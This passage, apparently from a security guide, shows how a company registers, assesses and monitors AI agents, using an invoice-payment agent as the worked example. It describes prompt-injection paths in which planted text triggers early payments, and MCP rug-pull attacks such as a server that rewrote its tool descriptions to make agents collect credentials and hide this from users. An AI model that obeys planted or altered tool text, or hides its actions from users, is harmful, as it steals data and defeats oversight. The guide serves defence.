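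where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. From five o'clock on Friday to nine on Monday is 64 hours, so a limit of £5,000 allows a loss of £15,000 over an ordinary weekend. Over Easter, when the office closes from Thursday evening to Tuesday morning, the figure is £25,000.

The person who accepts this risk needs the authority to lose that much money. Most companies already limit what each manager may spend and can apply the same limits to this risk. If the finance manager can approve spending up to £10,000, a possible loss of £15,000 has to go to the finance director. The assessor should not accept the risk, because the loss would fall on a department whose business the assessor knows only from outside.

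The shut-off procedure should specify the order of its steps. If someone stops the agent's program first, payments already in the queue will still go out, and an attacker who has stolen the payment key can keep using it. The person on duty should therefore disable the key first.

### The invoice agent's entry

The completed entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Finance manager; deputy: head of accounts |
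| Purpose | Match suppliers' invoices with purchase orders, queue payments, send standard replies |
| Forbidden uses | Paying an account that no clerk has verified (payment system prevents it); sending one supplier's data to another (fixed replies prevent it); handling staff expenses (managers enforce this) |
| Identity | The agent's own mail account, read-only database login and payment key |
| Model | Hosted, version of 14 August 2026, automatic upgrades off; the provider receives all messages |
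| Tools | Read mailbox 3.2; open attachments 0.9, no network access; query supplier database 1.5, without free text or bank details; send email 3.2, fixed replies only; queue payments 2.1, by supplier number |
| Entry points | Messages and attachments, both untrusted |
| Ranked paths | 1. Message or attachment to payment: a supplier with an open order receives money early. 2. Message or attachment to email: a supplier receives a wrong answer about its own invoice |
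| Controls | In the payment system: verified accounts, order balances, £2,000 per payment and £5,000 in any 24 hours without a clerk. In the agent's program: fixed steps and replies |
| Attack tests | 10–20 November 2026: 60 planted texts, five runs each. Three led to early payments, all within the limits. No other forbidden result |
| Limit tests | 10 November: failed, because the daily total reset at midnight. 13 November: passed, with a rolling 24-hour total |
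| Ordinary work | 200 old invoices: 176 correct, 22 passed to a clerk unnecessarily, two wrong replies |
| Residual risk | Up to £15,000 over a weekend, to a known supplier. Accepted by the finance director, 25 November 2026 |
| Conditions | £1,000 limit in any 24 hours for the first month; a clerk compares payments with deliveries every working morning; the owner disables the payment key over public holidays |
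| Shut-off | The finance or IT duty officer disables the payment key, then the agent's accounts, then cancels unreleased payments. Clerks take over the mailbox. Rehearsed on 18 November in six minutes |
| Expiry | 25 May 2027 |
| Decision | Approve with conditions |
| Reasons | Enforced limits cap the loss, the recipient is a known supplier, and the company can reclaim the money. Clerks verify all changes of bank details |

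The developers changed the database and payment tools to add the controls, so both tools now have newer versions than the ones in the department's request. An entry copied from the request would have listed the old versions as approved, and those still return bank details and accept any account number.

The attack tests confirmed the main remaining risk. Three planted texts caused the model to treat an invoice as ready for payment before the goods had arrived. The payment system could not stop these payments because the warehouse keeps its delivery records in another system. The finance director accepted the risk knowing that such an attack works. The morning comparison with deliveries is meant to catch it.

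The entry also records how many messages go to clerks unnecessarily, a drawback that the security results would not show. At a rate of 11%, that is about 440 of the 4,000 messages each month.

### Three possible decisions

Approval without conditions suits an agent whose controls all work before launch and need no regular help from staff. The invoice agent needs the clerk's morning check, so its approval has to be conditional.

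A useful condition specifies a person, a date or frequency, and what happens if it isn't met. "Staff will monitor the agent closely" has none of these. For the invoice agent, the condition is that a clerk records the comparison with deliveries each working morning, and the payment system disables the agent's key if no record appears by noon.

Departments often offer to add a missing control after launch. The assessor should not count this offer as a condition, because the path stays open until the control exists. For example, if the payment system had no daily limit and the department promised to add one three months after launch, planted text could cause any number of payments until then.

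Conditions work better for the phased launch that the six agencies recommend, in which the organisation uses continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw an agent's access. The invoice agent's first-month limit of £1,000 reduces the possible weekend loss to £3,000. The owner and the assessor must both agree before the limit rises to £5,000. Someone should review the month's payments first, because an automatic increase on 25 December would happen even if something had gone wrong.

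The company would have had to refuse the invoice agent as the department first submitted it, with permission to change suppliers' bank details and no daily limit. A refusal should stay in the register with its reasons and the changes that would reverse it. Otherwise the department can submit the same design again to a different assessor, and another department may buy the same product without learning of the problem. If nobody with enough authority will accept the residual risk, that also counts as a refusal, even if every test went well.

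### How much risk to accept

The finance director's decision conflicts with the introduction to the six agencies' guidance, which would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Other parts of the guidance are less strict. The agencies want a person, as well as several agents, to approve high-stakes actions, which suggests that agents may take part in them. The agencies may see the restriction as a starting point, because their conclusion advises organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks. But they also want oversight that stops an agent approved for low-risk tasks from taking on riskier ones by itself, and they put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

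OpenAI, Meta and David C of the NCSC look first at the damage a hijacked agent could do. Under any of their approaches, the company could register a payment agent if it had contained that damage well enough. The NCSC also helped write the six-agency guidance, so the two positions are probably closer than the agencies' introduction suggests.

The disagreement depends largely on whether an organisation can trust its own analysis of the damage. The rule that the invoice agent could email only addresses on file looked sound until the assessor noticed that the agent could change those addresses. A company that missed this would have believed it had contained the damage. A rule against sensitive tasks protects companies that make such mistakes, and the agencies are writing for many organisations that have never assessed an agent before.

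However, the name of a task is a poor guide to its risk. A stranger could use an agent that summarises a director's email to extract confidential letters if the director's mail program loads images in the summaries, even though the task sounds harmless. The invoice agent can do less damage, although its job sounds riskier. To apply the agencies' rule properly, a company would have to work out what each agent could do, which is the analysis the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

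Containment is a stronger argument for approving an agent that handles money than one that handles sensitive data. The company can cap a payment and ask a supplier to return it, but it cannot recall a leaked medical record, and leaking even one may be unacceptable. A sensible policy is to follow the agencies' advice unless enforced limits cap the harm and the company could recover from it. The owner of an agent approved as an exception should have to explain in the register entry why both conditions are met.

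### A short form for simpler agents

A full assessment of every agent would take more time than most companies have. The assessor can use a short form for any agent that does not meet a stated risk test. A reasonable test is that an agent needs the full assessment if it can perform a consequential action and at least one of the following is true:

- it reads untrusted text;
- the worst thing it could do would cost over £10,000, disclose confidential data or stop an important service.

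The second criterion covers employees who attack an internal agent, such as the insider who asks a patching agent to delete the firewall logs. The company chooses the amount.

Willison's lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two would be too lenient for this purpose, because each would exempt some agents that read strangers' text and change things. The only downside of a stricter test at this stage is some extra assessment work.

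An agent that summarises public notices for one employee reads untrusted text, so the choice between a full assessment and the short form depends on whether the agent can do anything consequential. If the model can request any web address, it can send data out, and the agent needs a full assessment. If a separate program downloads notices from a fixed list of sites, and the employee's screen loads no images or links, the short form is enough. The department requesting the agent would probably describe both versions as "reads public notices", so the assessor should check the tool list in the configuration before choosing a form.

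The short form keeps the owner, purpose, identity, model, tools, entry points, shut-off procedure and expiry date. It replaces the paths, controls and test results with a sentence explaining why the agent did not meet the risk test.

Suppose a company has 200 agents, and a full assessment takes five working days while a short one takes an hour. Giving every agent the full assessment would take 1,000 days. If only 40 agents meet the risk test for a full assessment, those take 200 days and the other 160 take about 20 days in total. The company saves more time when fewer agents meet the test, so it has an incentive to set the test too leniently. It can check for this each year by fully assessing a few randomly chosen agents that had only the short assessment.

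### How the entry gains force

A register that people only read cannot stop an agent. The six agencies advise organisations to tie each agent's identity to an authorised role, to refuse any agent or cryptographic key that is not in the register, and to restrict tools to an approved list with approved versions. One way to do this is to send every tool call through a gateway, a program that checks the call against the register:

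1. The agent calls a tool and proves its identity with its key.
2. The gateway looks for an approved, unexpired entry for that key. If there is none, it refuses the call.
3. The gateway checks that the entry includes the tool in the version the agent is using.
4. It compares the arguments with the limits in the entry.
5. It passes the call on or refuses it, and records the result.

A software update could move the invoice agent's attachment tool from version 0.9 to 1.0 overnight. The gateway would block the new version, and invoices would wait until someone reviewed it. The delay would frustrate the clerks, but the review is needed because version 1.0 might upload every file to an outside server.

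Access has to be checked on every call. If the invoice agent's access were checked only at startup, disabling its register entry would have no effect until the next restart. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a support agent receives broad access at startup and then relies on saved authorisation decisions. An attacker compromises a scheduling component and uses those decisions to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

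A program should generate the gateway's allow list from the register. If administrators copy it by hand, the two will soon differ. Generating the list automatically makes the register a target, because anyone who can edit it can give an agent more tools. No agent should be able to write to the register, and a change to permissions should need two people.

The agencies also advise organisations to compare the register periodically with the agents that are running. Any running agent missing from the register needs investigating, and an entry with no running agent may mean that unused keys are still valid. When an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the company may not be able to put a gateway in front of the agent's tools, but it can refuse the agent an account or a key to the company's own systems.

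Even a strict gateway has two important gaps. A hijacked invoice agent still has its valid key, so the gateway will accept every call within the agent's limits. An unregistered agent may also get through if an employee lets it log in with their password, because the receiving system identifies it as an ordinary member of staff.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has proposed a national register that would help services tell a person from an agent acting for that person. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed the idea of digital identities for agents. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) lists restrictions that users should be able to set, such as allowing an agent only to view data, prepare a payment or act within a financial limit. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*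 describes agents with limited powers whose actions others can verify and audit.

The bill that followed centres on an "agent code" that a person can register to link themselves to an agent. According to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, a central database would show which agent acts on whose behalf. Registration would be voluntary and at first open only to private individuals, with one agent each, so the invoice company could not use it.

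Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous in its existing form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registering agents achieves nothing unless they also get authentication as strong as Estonian identity cards provide. He said the country's overall security would fall if people gave all their authority to an agent with weaker protection. He also objected that the government was changing the law before anyone had developed the technology. The country's IT association, ITL, wanted the bill to make clearer that the person remains responsible for what the agent does. No ministry approved the bill by the deadline, although the Government Office did.

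The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, replied that legal and technical work were going on in parallel and that the law had to be ready when the technology was. She said that if a secure system proved impossible or too expensive, the law would do no harm because nobody would have to use it. The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*). The bill aims to distinguish people from their agents and to make agents' actions secure, verifiable and traceable to a person, according to the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev (2026, *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise*).

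Vahtras is right that an unused law would do little damage. Ansper's objection is about what happens if people do use the codes, and it applies to a company's register too. If the invoice agent's entry contains only a name, any program that gives that name can use the agent's permissions, so the entry has to include a key that other programs cannot easily copy.

Strong authentication would not prevent prompt injection. If planted text made a registered agent submit a false tax return, the code would correctly identify the taxpayer, and ITL's principle would make the taxpayer responsible. The finance director accepts similar responsibility for the invoice agent, but only after seeing its paths, limits and test results. A private person registering an agent code would need equivalent information to make the same kind of decision.

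### What other instruments require

The existing instruments that companies can use in an assessment differ in purpose and level of detail. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), has seven yes-or-no questions about an agent's identity, logs, human control, model safeguards, tool restrictions, filters and testing. It relates the answers to two risks, unwanted actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, and lists the measures in place and those to consider.

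| Field | Six agencies | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Policies assign ownership of the risk | Absent |
| Identity | Each agent has its own keys | Asks whether the agent has its own identity |
| Tools and versions | Approved list | Asks about access and restrictions, but requires no list |
| Entry points | Controls wherever information enters | Asks about screening of requests |
| Ranked paths | Threat model, and a classification of actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility | Absent |
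| Test results | Adversarial tests, including in a sandbox | Asks whether anyone has tested for prompt injection |
| Accepted risk | Owners understand and accept the risks of components | Absent |
| Shut-off | Tested procedures for containing a compromised agent | Absent |
| Expiry date | Regular reviews, but no expiry date for an approval | Absent |

As first submitted, the invoice agent could have received a yes on most of Google's seven questions. It had logs, a model with some built-in resistance, a £2,000 payment limit and human approval above that. With a mail filter, its own login and an afternoon of testing, it could have received a yes on all seven and still paid a stranger £38,000 in one night. Google intends the questions to start conversations and does not present them as a substitute for professional advice. They are useful for that purpose, as long as nobody treats seven yes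 answers as an approval.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually offer something more detailed. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists proposed overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems. An overlay adapts the controls in SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. NIST began consulting on the project in August 2025, but by its October 2026 update it had posted an outline only for predictive AI. That update mainly renamed the project, after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A company that already uses SP 800-53 could eventually use the single-agent overlay to choose controls, but should not delay an assessment to wait for it.

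The six agencies also refer readers to the UK government's code of practice for AI cyber security, baseline requirements from the European standards body ETSI (EN 304 223), and OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Singapore also has a framework for agentic AI. A company that already uses one of these can keep it and compare it with the fields of the register entry. A list of risks may help the assessor notice a forgotten path, but the company still has to record its own tools, limits and decision.

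### When the form becomes paperwork

Staff who have filled in many security questionnaires may expect, with some reason, that this one will be another formality. The six agencies alone recommend more than 100 practices, and a company that turned each into a tick box would have a long form that few people read carefully. Busy departments would copy the answers from their last application, and busy assessors would approve them.

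This usually leaves signs in the register:

- entries for different agents have the same ranked paths, word for word;
- the residual risk is "low" everywhere, with no amount;
- the test results come from the model's developer, or have no failures and no number of attempts;
- the owner has left the company, or does not know about the agent;
- the deadline for a condition has passed and the agent is still running;
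- the company has approved every agent that anyone has submitted.

None of these proves that an agent is unsafe. A company might never refuse an application because departments talk to the assessor early and change their designs before they apply. In that case, the entries should show what changed, as the invoice agent's entry does by recording the removed web tool and the new payment limits.

An auditor learns more by comparing entries with the running systems. The auditor can choose ten agents at random, check their tools and permissions against the register, and ask the person on duty to shut one of them off in a rehearsal. If that person has to phone a developer to find out where the key is, the shut-off field doesn't reflect what the person on duty can actually do.

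Enforcement keeps some fields of the register entry accurate because people report missing permissions. If the invoice agent's entry leaves out a tool it needs, the gateway blocks the tool and a clerk complains. But if the entry includes an unneeded permission to update supplier records, the agent works just as well and nobody complains, so the auditor should look for excess permissions first.

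## Keeping the assessment current

An approved assessment can go out of date. In a scenario by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation checks a procurement agent's broad permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the agent's output and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool and gains the procurement agent's privileges. Because the logs attribute the attacker's actions to a trusted agent, those actions look legitimate and staff are slow to notice them.

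The permissions were too broad from the first day, but the rest of this failure happened after approval. Once other agents acted on the procurement agent's output, one false contract record could do more damage than before. Nobody had an obvious reason to review the procurement agent, because the agent itself hadn't changed. The tool also still counted as low-risk, although an attacker now controlled it.

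The invoice agent's register entry is accurate when the finance director signs it on 25 November 2026. By spring, the payment provider may have updated its tool, and the clerks may have stopped comparing payments with deliveries. The entry stays accurate only if someone reopens it after such changes.

### Reassessment triggers

A reassessment trigger is a change or event that makes all or part of an approved assessment invalid until somebody reviews it.

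| Trigger | Review | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New or changed tool | Partial | Record what the tool reads and changes, then trace and test the paths it adds |
| New data source | Partial | Label the source and trace its path to every consequential action |
| Wider permissions | Partial | Recalculate the worst result of each affected path, and find someone with the authority to accept it |
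| New model version | Partial | Rerun the saved tests, then attack the new model with fresh texts |
| Less human approval | Full | Rank all the paths again without the missing check |
| New users | Partial for employees, full for outsiders | Work out the effective permissions of the most privileged user; treat what outsiders type as an entry point |
| Incident | Full | Stop or restrict the agent, find the path, and find out why the assessment missed or underrated it |
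| New class of attack | Partial | Search the register for agents with the affected tools or entry points, and test those |
| Expiry | Full | Start again from the running system, not from the old entry |

A partial review is enough when the assessor can tell beforehand which paths the change affects. A new tool adds paths but usually doesn't change the existing ones. An incident may require a full review because it may show that an assumption behind the whole assessment was false.

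A change that reduces human approval needs a full review because one person's check often limits the damage from several attack paths. The accepted loss of £15,000 depends on a clerk comparing payments with deliveries every working morning. If the clerk did this once a week, a dishonest supplier could collect up to £35,000 between checks (seven days at £5,000 a day).

Staff will report some triggers without being asked. For example, a department that wants a new tool has to request it, because the gateway blocks it until then. Staff won't report that they are paying less attention to approvals, but the approval log can help show this. If clerks used to take 90 seconds to approve a payment and now take four seconds, the approval step has probably weakened, even though the written procedure is the same.

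### Tools altered after approval

Security researchers call it a rug pull when a tool changes for the worse after a user has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, lists several forms. The operator of the tool's server can replace a harmless description with a harmful one, send calls to a different server, or add a backdoor to the code while leaving the description unchanged. The operator can also make many small changes, none of which looks suspicious alone.

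The coding program Cursor had a flaw, known as MCPoison, that tied a user's approval to the name of a server's entry in a configuration file. After the user approved the entry, anyone who could edit the file could replace the command that starts the server, and Cursor would not ask for approval again. Since version 1.3, any change to the entry, even an added space, brings the approval prompt back, according to Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval*.

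*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar Security, gives the most detailed recent case. It describes an MCP server that offered two tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, returned new tool descriptions with instructions for the agent to look for sensitive information, including cloud credentials and SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried each tool once would have seen nothing wrong.

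The attacker distributed the server through GitHub by proposing changes to other people's projects that would add it to their configuration. One account submitted 23 proposals within 74 minutes on 10 August 2026. When Fogel reviewed them, the projects had closed 19 and accepted none through GitHub's usual process. A 2025 attack got further, with a counterfeit package called postmark-mcp that gained users before an update made it secretly copy outgoing email.

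It is unclear how much harm these attacks have done. As of April 2026, the security vendor PolicyLayer had found no confirmed attack of this kind on a production system with named victims. Fogel reports no victims of Deadbugz either. But the postmark-mcp case shows that attackers do alter tools people already use, and the technique requires little skill from someone who controls the server.

### Hashing tool definitions

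A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text of any length. Changing one character gives a different code, and nobody can feasibly write a second text with the same code. A company can therefore detect any change to a tool's definition by comparing hashes.

1. At approval, a program fetches each tool's name, description and input format, the form in which the tool expects its arguments.
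2. The program puts these fields in a fixed order with standard spacing, so that trivial differences do not matter.
3. It calculates the hash and stores it in the register, together with the full text.
4. When the agent starts, the gateway fetches the definitions again and recalculates the hashes.
5. If a hash matches, the model receives the definition. Otherwise, the gateway withholds the tool and tells the owner.

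The hash shows only that something has changed, so the reviewer needs the stored text to see what it was. The gateway must also compare hashes before the model reads the new definition, because tool poisoning works through the description even if the agent never calls the tool.

Checking only at start-up would miss the attack Fogel describes, in which the descriptions changed while the agent was running. The gateway should repeat the comparison whenever a server sends definitions. It should also hash any ready-made prompts the server offers, because the malicious server changed those too.

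Even then, a hash covers only the text that went into it.

| What changes after approval | Does the definition's hash change? | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Description or input format | Yes | Compare the hashes |
| Command that starts a local server | No | Hash the configuration entry |
| Code of a local server | No | Hash the installed package |
| Code of a remote server | No | Trial runs, which may miss it |

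Herkos, which makes a scanner that compares descriptions, concedes that the scanner would have missed MCPoison for the reason in the second row. The last row is the hardest to address. *Why MCP security is different* explains that the operator of a remote server can alter it at any time, whereas a local server changes only when someone installs an update. A company can inspect that update first, although few do. For a remote tool, the company has to rely on limiting what the tool receives. For example, if the mail provider's server started to copy the invoice agent's email, the server would get only the fixed replies and the details in them.

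Most mismatches will be harmless. For example, a maintainer may reword three tool descriptions in an update, and the gateway will block those tools when a developer installs it. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* suggests queuing changes with a new version number for approval, and raising an alarm if the description changed but the version did not. This is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond, but changes with a new version number still need approval because an attacker who controls the server can change that number too.

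### What MCP and registries check

MCP does not require any of these comparisons. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), which proposes a way to detect multi-step attacks, a server can change its tool definitions after approval, and the client (the part of the agent's software that connects to MCP servers) has no built-in way to notice. Huang and colleagues add that the protocol does not require clients to validate descriptions. Five of the seven clients they tested did not check descriptions for malicious content before use.

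The November 2025 version of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that programs show which tools the model can use. It also lets servers announce changes to their list of tools. These announcements are useful when they come from a trustworthy server, but the protocol leaves it to the server to send them. The server Fogel describes declared support for these announcements, which can prompt a client to fetch the altered descriptions.

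The 28 July 2026 version made it somewhat easier to compare tool definitions with the approved ones, but did not require it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) recommends that servers list tools in a consistent order, so a program can hash the whole list without false alarms from reordering. The list should also no longer differ between connections, but a malicious server can ignore that rule. Each list must now state how long a client may treat it as fresh, but Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results* describes this period as an estimate, and a server may change its tools before it ends. The changelog does not mention comparing a definition with the approved one or asking the user for approval again.

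Tool names now also appear in the header of each request, so gateways can authorise calls from the header alone, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. A gateway can use the header to refuse a tool that the company has never approved, but it must still read the rest of the request to enforce the invoice agent's limits on arguments. A draft of the Model Context Protocol specification requires some clients to reject tool definitions with malformed header settings, but a definition with valid settings can still contain a description written by an attacker.

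CoSAI (2026), an AI security coalition, is working with the protocol's maintainers on recommended improvements, which later versions may include. Until then, a company can use separate software such as MCP-Scan. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences, describes it as a scanner that pins trusted tools and checks lists of permitted tools before an agent runs.

Some commercial agent registries enforce their approvals, while others only record them. Before buying one, the company should connect a test tool, have the registry approve it, and then change one word of the tool's description. If the agent can still use the tool, the registry is not enforcing its approvals. The company should repeat the test while the agent is running, and again with a changed start-up command.

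### Comparing the register with the running systems

Hashes do not cover the rest of the register entry. For the invoice agent, a nightly program could also compare

- the model version, and whether automatic upgrades are still off;
- everything the agent's identity may do, including rights from groups;
- the limits set in the payment system;
- the file of standing instructions, by its hash.

Suppose an administrator adds the agent to the "Finance Operations" group to fix a mailbox problem, and the next morning the owner receives a report that the agent can now open the payroll folder. The owner can remove the permission or request a review, but should not simply edit the register entry to match. If staff update the register whenever it differs from the running system, the comparison will always pass, even when nobody has approved the agent's permissions.

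Matching settings do not guarantee that the controls work. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists ways an agent can run without effective control even with the toolkit installed. For example, the toolkit allows every action if nobody loads a policy file. The nightly program should therefore also attempt a call that the gateway ought to refuse. It could request the invoice agent's withdrawn web tool, using an address that belongs to the company so that the call does no harm if the gateway wrongly accepts it.

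In a separate check, the company compares the whole register with the agents that are running, to find any that are missing from it. It collects the running agents' identities from sources including the accounts in its identity system, the gateway's log and the bills from model providers. It matches them with the register by key, because anybody can copy a name. If the register has 200 entries and 194 of the 209 running agents match one, 15 agents are unregistered and six entries have no running agent. The company should block the 15 agents until someone registers them, and disable the keys for the six entries unless their owners can explain why they still need them.

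The gateway's log can also show which agents use the output of which others. In the procurement scenario, the log would have revealed the growing reliance on one agent. When an agent starts using another agent's output, the assessor treats that output as a new data source.

### When the model changes

A new model version leaves the invoice agent's paths and limits as they were, but it can change how often planted text succeeds and how well the agent does its ordinary work. The provider will eventually withdraw the approved version, so the company should save all its original tests in a form it can rerun.

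The saved attacks are useful mainly for detecting when a new model is worse than the old one. Testers wrote them for the old model, so a new one may resist them all and still fail against slightly different text. The testers should therefore spend at least a day attacking the new model before the assessor records any improvement.

In the original tests of ordinary work, the old version handled 176 of 200 invoices correctly. If the new one handles 168, the difference could easily be due to chance, since the same model may not give the same answer twice. Reading the invoices on which the two versions differ is more informative than comparing the totals. Eight more invoices sent to clerks would be a nuisance, but eight payments for the wrong amount would be a reason to stay with the old version while it is available.

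The company should switch only after the tests and keep the old version ready for a few weeks. The six agencies recommend versioning and rollback for the same reason.

### A partial review

In February 2027, the finance department asks to connect the invoice agent to the team's shared calendar. The agent would look up expected delivery dates and add reminders for the clerks. The company's own developers have written the tool.

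The calendar is a new entry point, and adding a reminder is a new consequential action. If an agent has m entry points and n actions, and a change adds a entry points and b actions, the number of new paths is

(m + a)(n + b) − mn = mb + an + ab.

The original matrix had five of each, so adding one of each increases the number of paths from 25 to 36. The assessor has to study only the 11 new paths.

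| New paths | Number | First result |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar to web address, supplier record or saved note | 3 | Closed, because the agent no longer has these actions |
| Web page, supplier field or saved note to reminder | 3 | Closed, because the agent no longer reads these sources |
| Calendar to payment | 1 | A false delivery date makes an invoice look ready to pay |
| Calendar to email | 1 | A supplier receives a wrong answer about its own invoice |
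| Message or attachment to reminder | 2 | A clerk reads a reminder to phone the attacker's number |
| Calendar to reminder | 1 | Planted text copies itself into later runs |

The earlier controls close six paths within minutes. The other five need work because the mail system automatically adds invitations from outsiders to the calendar, which makes the calendar untrusted even though the tool is in-house. The last row is the most serious because the agent could write a reminder one night and read it the next. This would bring back the kind of memory that the company removed along with the saved notes.

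The assessor asks that the tool return only the dates of entries that employees created, without titles or notes, and that the agent be able to add only a fixed reminder with an invoice number. With these changes, an outsider cannot put text into the model's input through the calendar or write to the clerks through a reminder. A clerk might still copy a false delivery date from a supplier's email, which could lead to an early payment. The payment limits apply to that payment too, so the accepted loss stays at £15,000.

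Before leaving the other 25 paths alone, the assessor has to check whether any existing control relies on the calendar. One does, because the owner relies on a calendar reminder to disable the payment key over public holidays. If the tool could delete entries, planted text could cause the agent to delete the reminder before Easter, raising the possible loss to £25,000. The developers therefore let the tool add entries but not change or delete them.

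Finally, the testers write new attacks for the open paths and rerun the old ones, because the extra tool description is now part of the model's input in every run. The tool's version and hash go into the register. The expiry date stays at 25 May 2027 so that a department can't postpone the full review indefinitely by making small changes.

### Logs, blocked calls and new attacks

*ChainWatch* notes that MCP does not require a log of tool calls, so an attack that takes several steps may leave no record in the protocol. The July version also began phasing out MCP's own logging feature and refers developers to other standards. The company should log each tool call at the gateway, including the message that started the run, the tool and its version, the arguments, and whether the gateway allowed the call. The six agencies advise denying agents write access to logs so that a hijacked agent cannot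 remove the evidence.

A blocked call may mean that the register lacks a permission the agent needs, that the model made a mistake, or that someone is attacking the agent. The assessor reads the message that led to the call to find out which. Suppose that in one week the payment system refuses nine requests to pay a supplier with no open order, and all nine follow messages from one sender with planted text in the attachments. The limits worked, so the worst result in the assessment stays the same, but the company now has evidence of a real attacker. The assessor adds the planted texts to the saved tests and checks whether the sender has written to other agents.

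The agencies also want organisations to prioritise incidents in which a safeguard triggered or a reviewer refused an action, and to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. For the invoice agent, the daily limit could drop back to £1,000 after three early payments in a week, until the owner and the assessor have investigated them.

Having no blocked calls is weak evidence of safety, because an attack that stays within the limits triggers nothing. The three successful texts in the original tests all stayed within the limits. The clerk's morning comparison is more likely to find such an attack, so the clerk should report every early payment to the assessor as well as asking for the money back.

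The company may also need to reopen an assessment after news about other organisations' agents. When OWASP or MITRE ATLAS adds an attack to its catalogue, someone at the company works out which tools or entry points the attack needs and searches the register for them. If the new attack works through saved memory, for example, a search might find 12 of the company's 200 agents. The invoice agent would not be among them, and one line in its entry would be enough to record that. Reports such as Fogel's are even easier to use because they include the malicious server's address. The company can block the address and search its configuration files for it the same day.

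### Review intervals

Official guidance gives little help with how often to repeat a full review. The six agencies ask for regular security assessments, regular outside reviews of privileged architectures, and periodic reconciliation of the register, but they do not define "regular" or "periodic". They also cite no evidence favouring six months over twelve. The invoice agent's expiry after six months is therefore a matter of judgement.

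If a change is equally likely on any day, and only the scheduled review would reveal it, it stays undetected for half the interval between reviews on average. That is three months for a six-monthly review and about 12 hours for a nightly comparison. The altered Cline release was available for only eight hours, and the server Fogel describes changed after three tool calls, so a scheduled review would have been far too slow for either. Companies should run the automatic checks as often as they can and use full reviews for what programs cannot check, such as whether the clerks still do their part.

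Staff time limits how often the company can do full reviews. At five working days each, two full reviews a year for the 40 agents that need them would take 400 days. Reviewing the ten agents that can do the most damage twice a year and the other 30 once would take 250. The company can then adjust the intervals from experience. A longer interval is reasonable if several full reviews in a row find nothing that the automatic checks had missed.

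### Agents that find tools while running

Some agents do not have a fixed list of tools. *MCP*, a user's bug report on Cursor's forum, describes a server that offers only one tool at start-up. The agent uses that tool to find others as it needs them, which keeps the model's input short for people who connect several servers. The user complained that neither Cursor nor the coding agent Claude Code recognised tools that a server added during a session. Other clients may recognise them, and developers want the feature.

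A pre-deployment assessment that only lists tools is pointless for agents that can find new tools by themselves. The assessor cannot trace a path to an action that nobody knows about yet, and a register entry with five approved tools is soon wrong if the agent can find a sixth.

The simplest response is to deny unapproved tools by default. The gateway removes them from the tool list before the list reaches the model, and refuses any call to them. Microsoft recommends this mode for its toolkit, and warns that rules based on names fail if a tool registers under an unexpected name. The agent can still search for tools, but it finds only those in the register. This has no drawback for the invoice agent. But a research agent that often needs unfamiliar data sources would become much less useful, or its owner would have to request partial reviews every week.

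Such an agent could have approval for a class of tools, for example any tool that only reads public data. MCP's tool annotations seem to suit this purpose, since they let a server describe a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as reaching outside its local environment (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the server's operator chooses the annotations, and Shi and colleagues found that about a tenth of tool descriptions did not match the code. The company should therefore enforce the limits of the class itself. If tools in the class run without credentials and on a machine with no company data, a tool mislabelled as read-only cannot change anything that belongs to the company. The agent must not hold confidential data either, because it could send that data to a new tool as part of an ordinary query.

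A third option is to decide at run time whether to allow each tool call. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a system in which the model can only propose actions and the surrounding program authorises them. The paper does not claim formal guarantees of safety. The rules in such a system can refer to data and destinations, so they also apply to new tools. One such rule is "Suppliers' bank details may go only to the payment system". Someone still has to use the assessment to decide beforehand which data matter and where they may go.

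The program also needs to know exactly which tool it is authorising. An MCP call includes the tool's name but not the version of the tool list that the model read, so the tool may have changed since then. tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* (2026) proposes adding the list's version or hash to each call so that the server can reject calls based on an old list. This would catch honest mistakes, but a malicious server could accept the call anyway, so the company's gateway should make the comparison itself.

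With any of these methods, the assessor spends less time on individual tools and more on the agent's credentials, data and network access, which the company still controls when the tools change. The objection remains strong for an agent that holds confidential data, can contact any server and may adopt any tool it finds. The assessor cannot state a worst case for that agent that will still hold the next day, so nobody can meaningfully accept the risk, and the company should refuse to register the agent.
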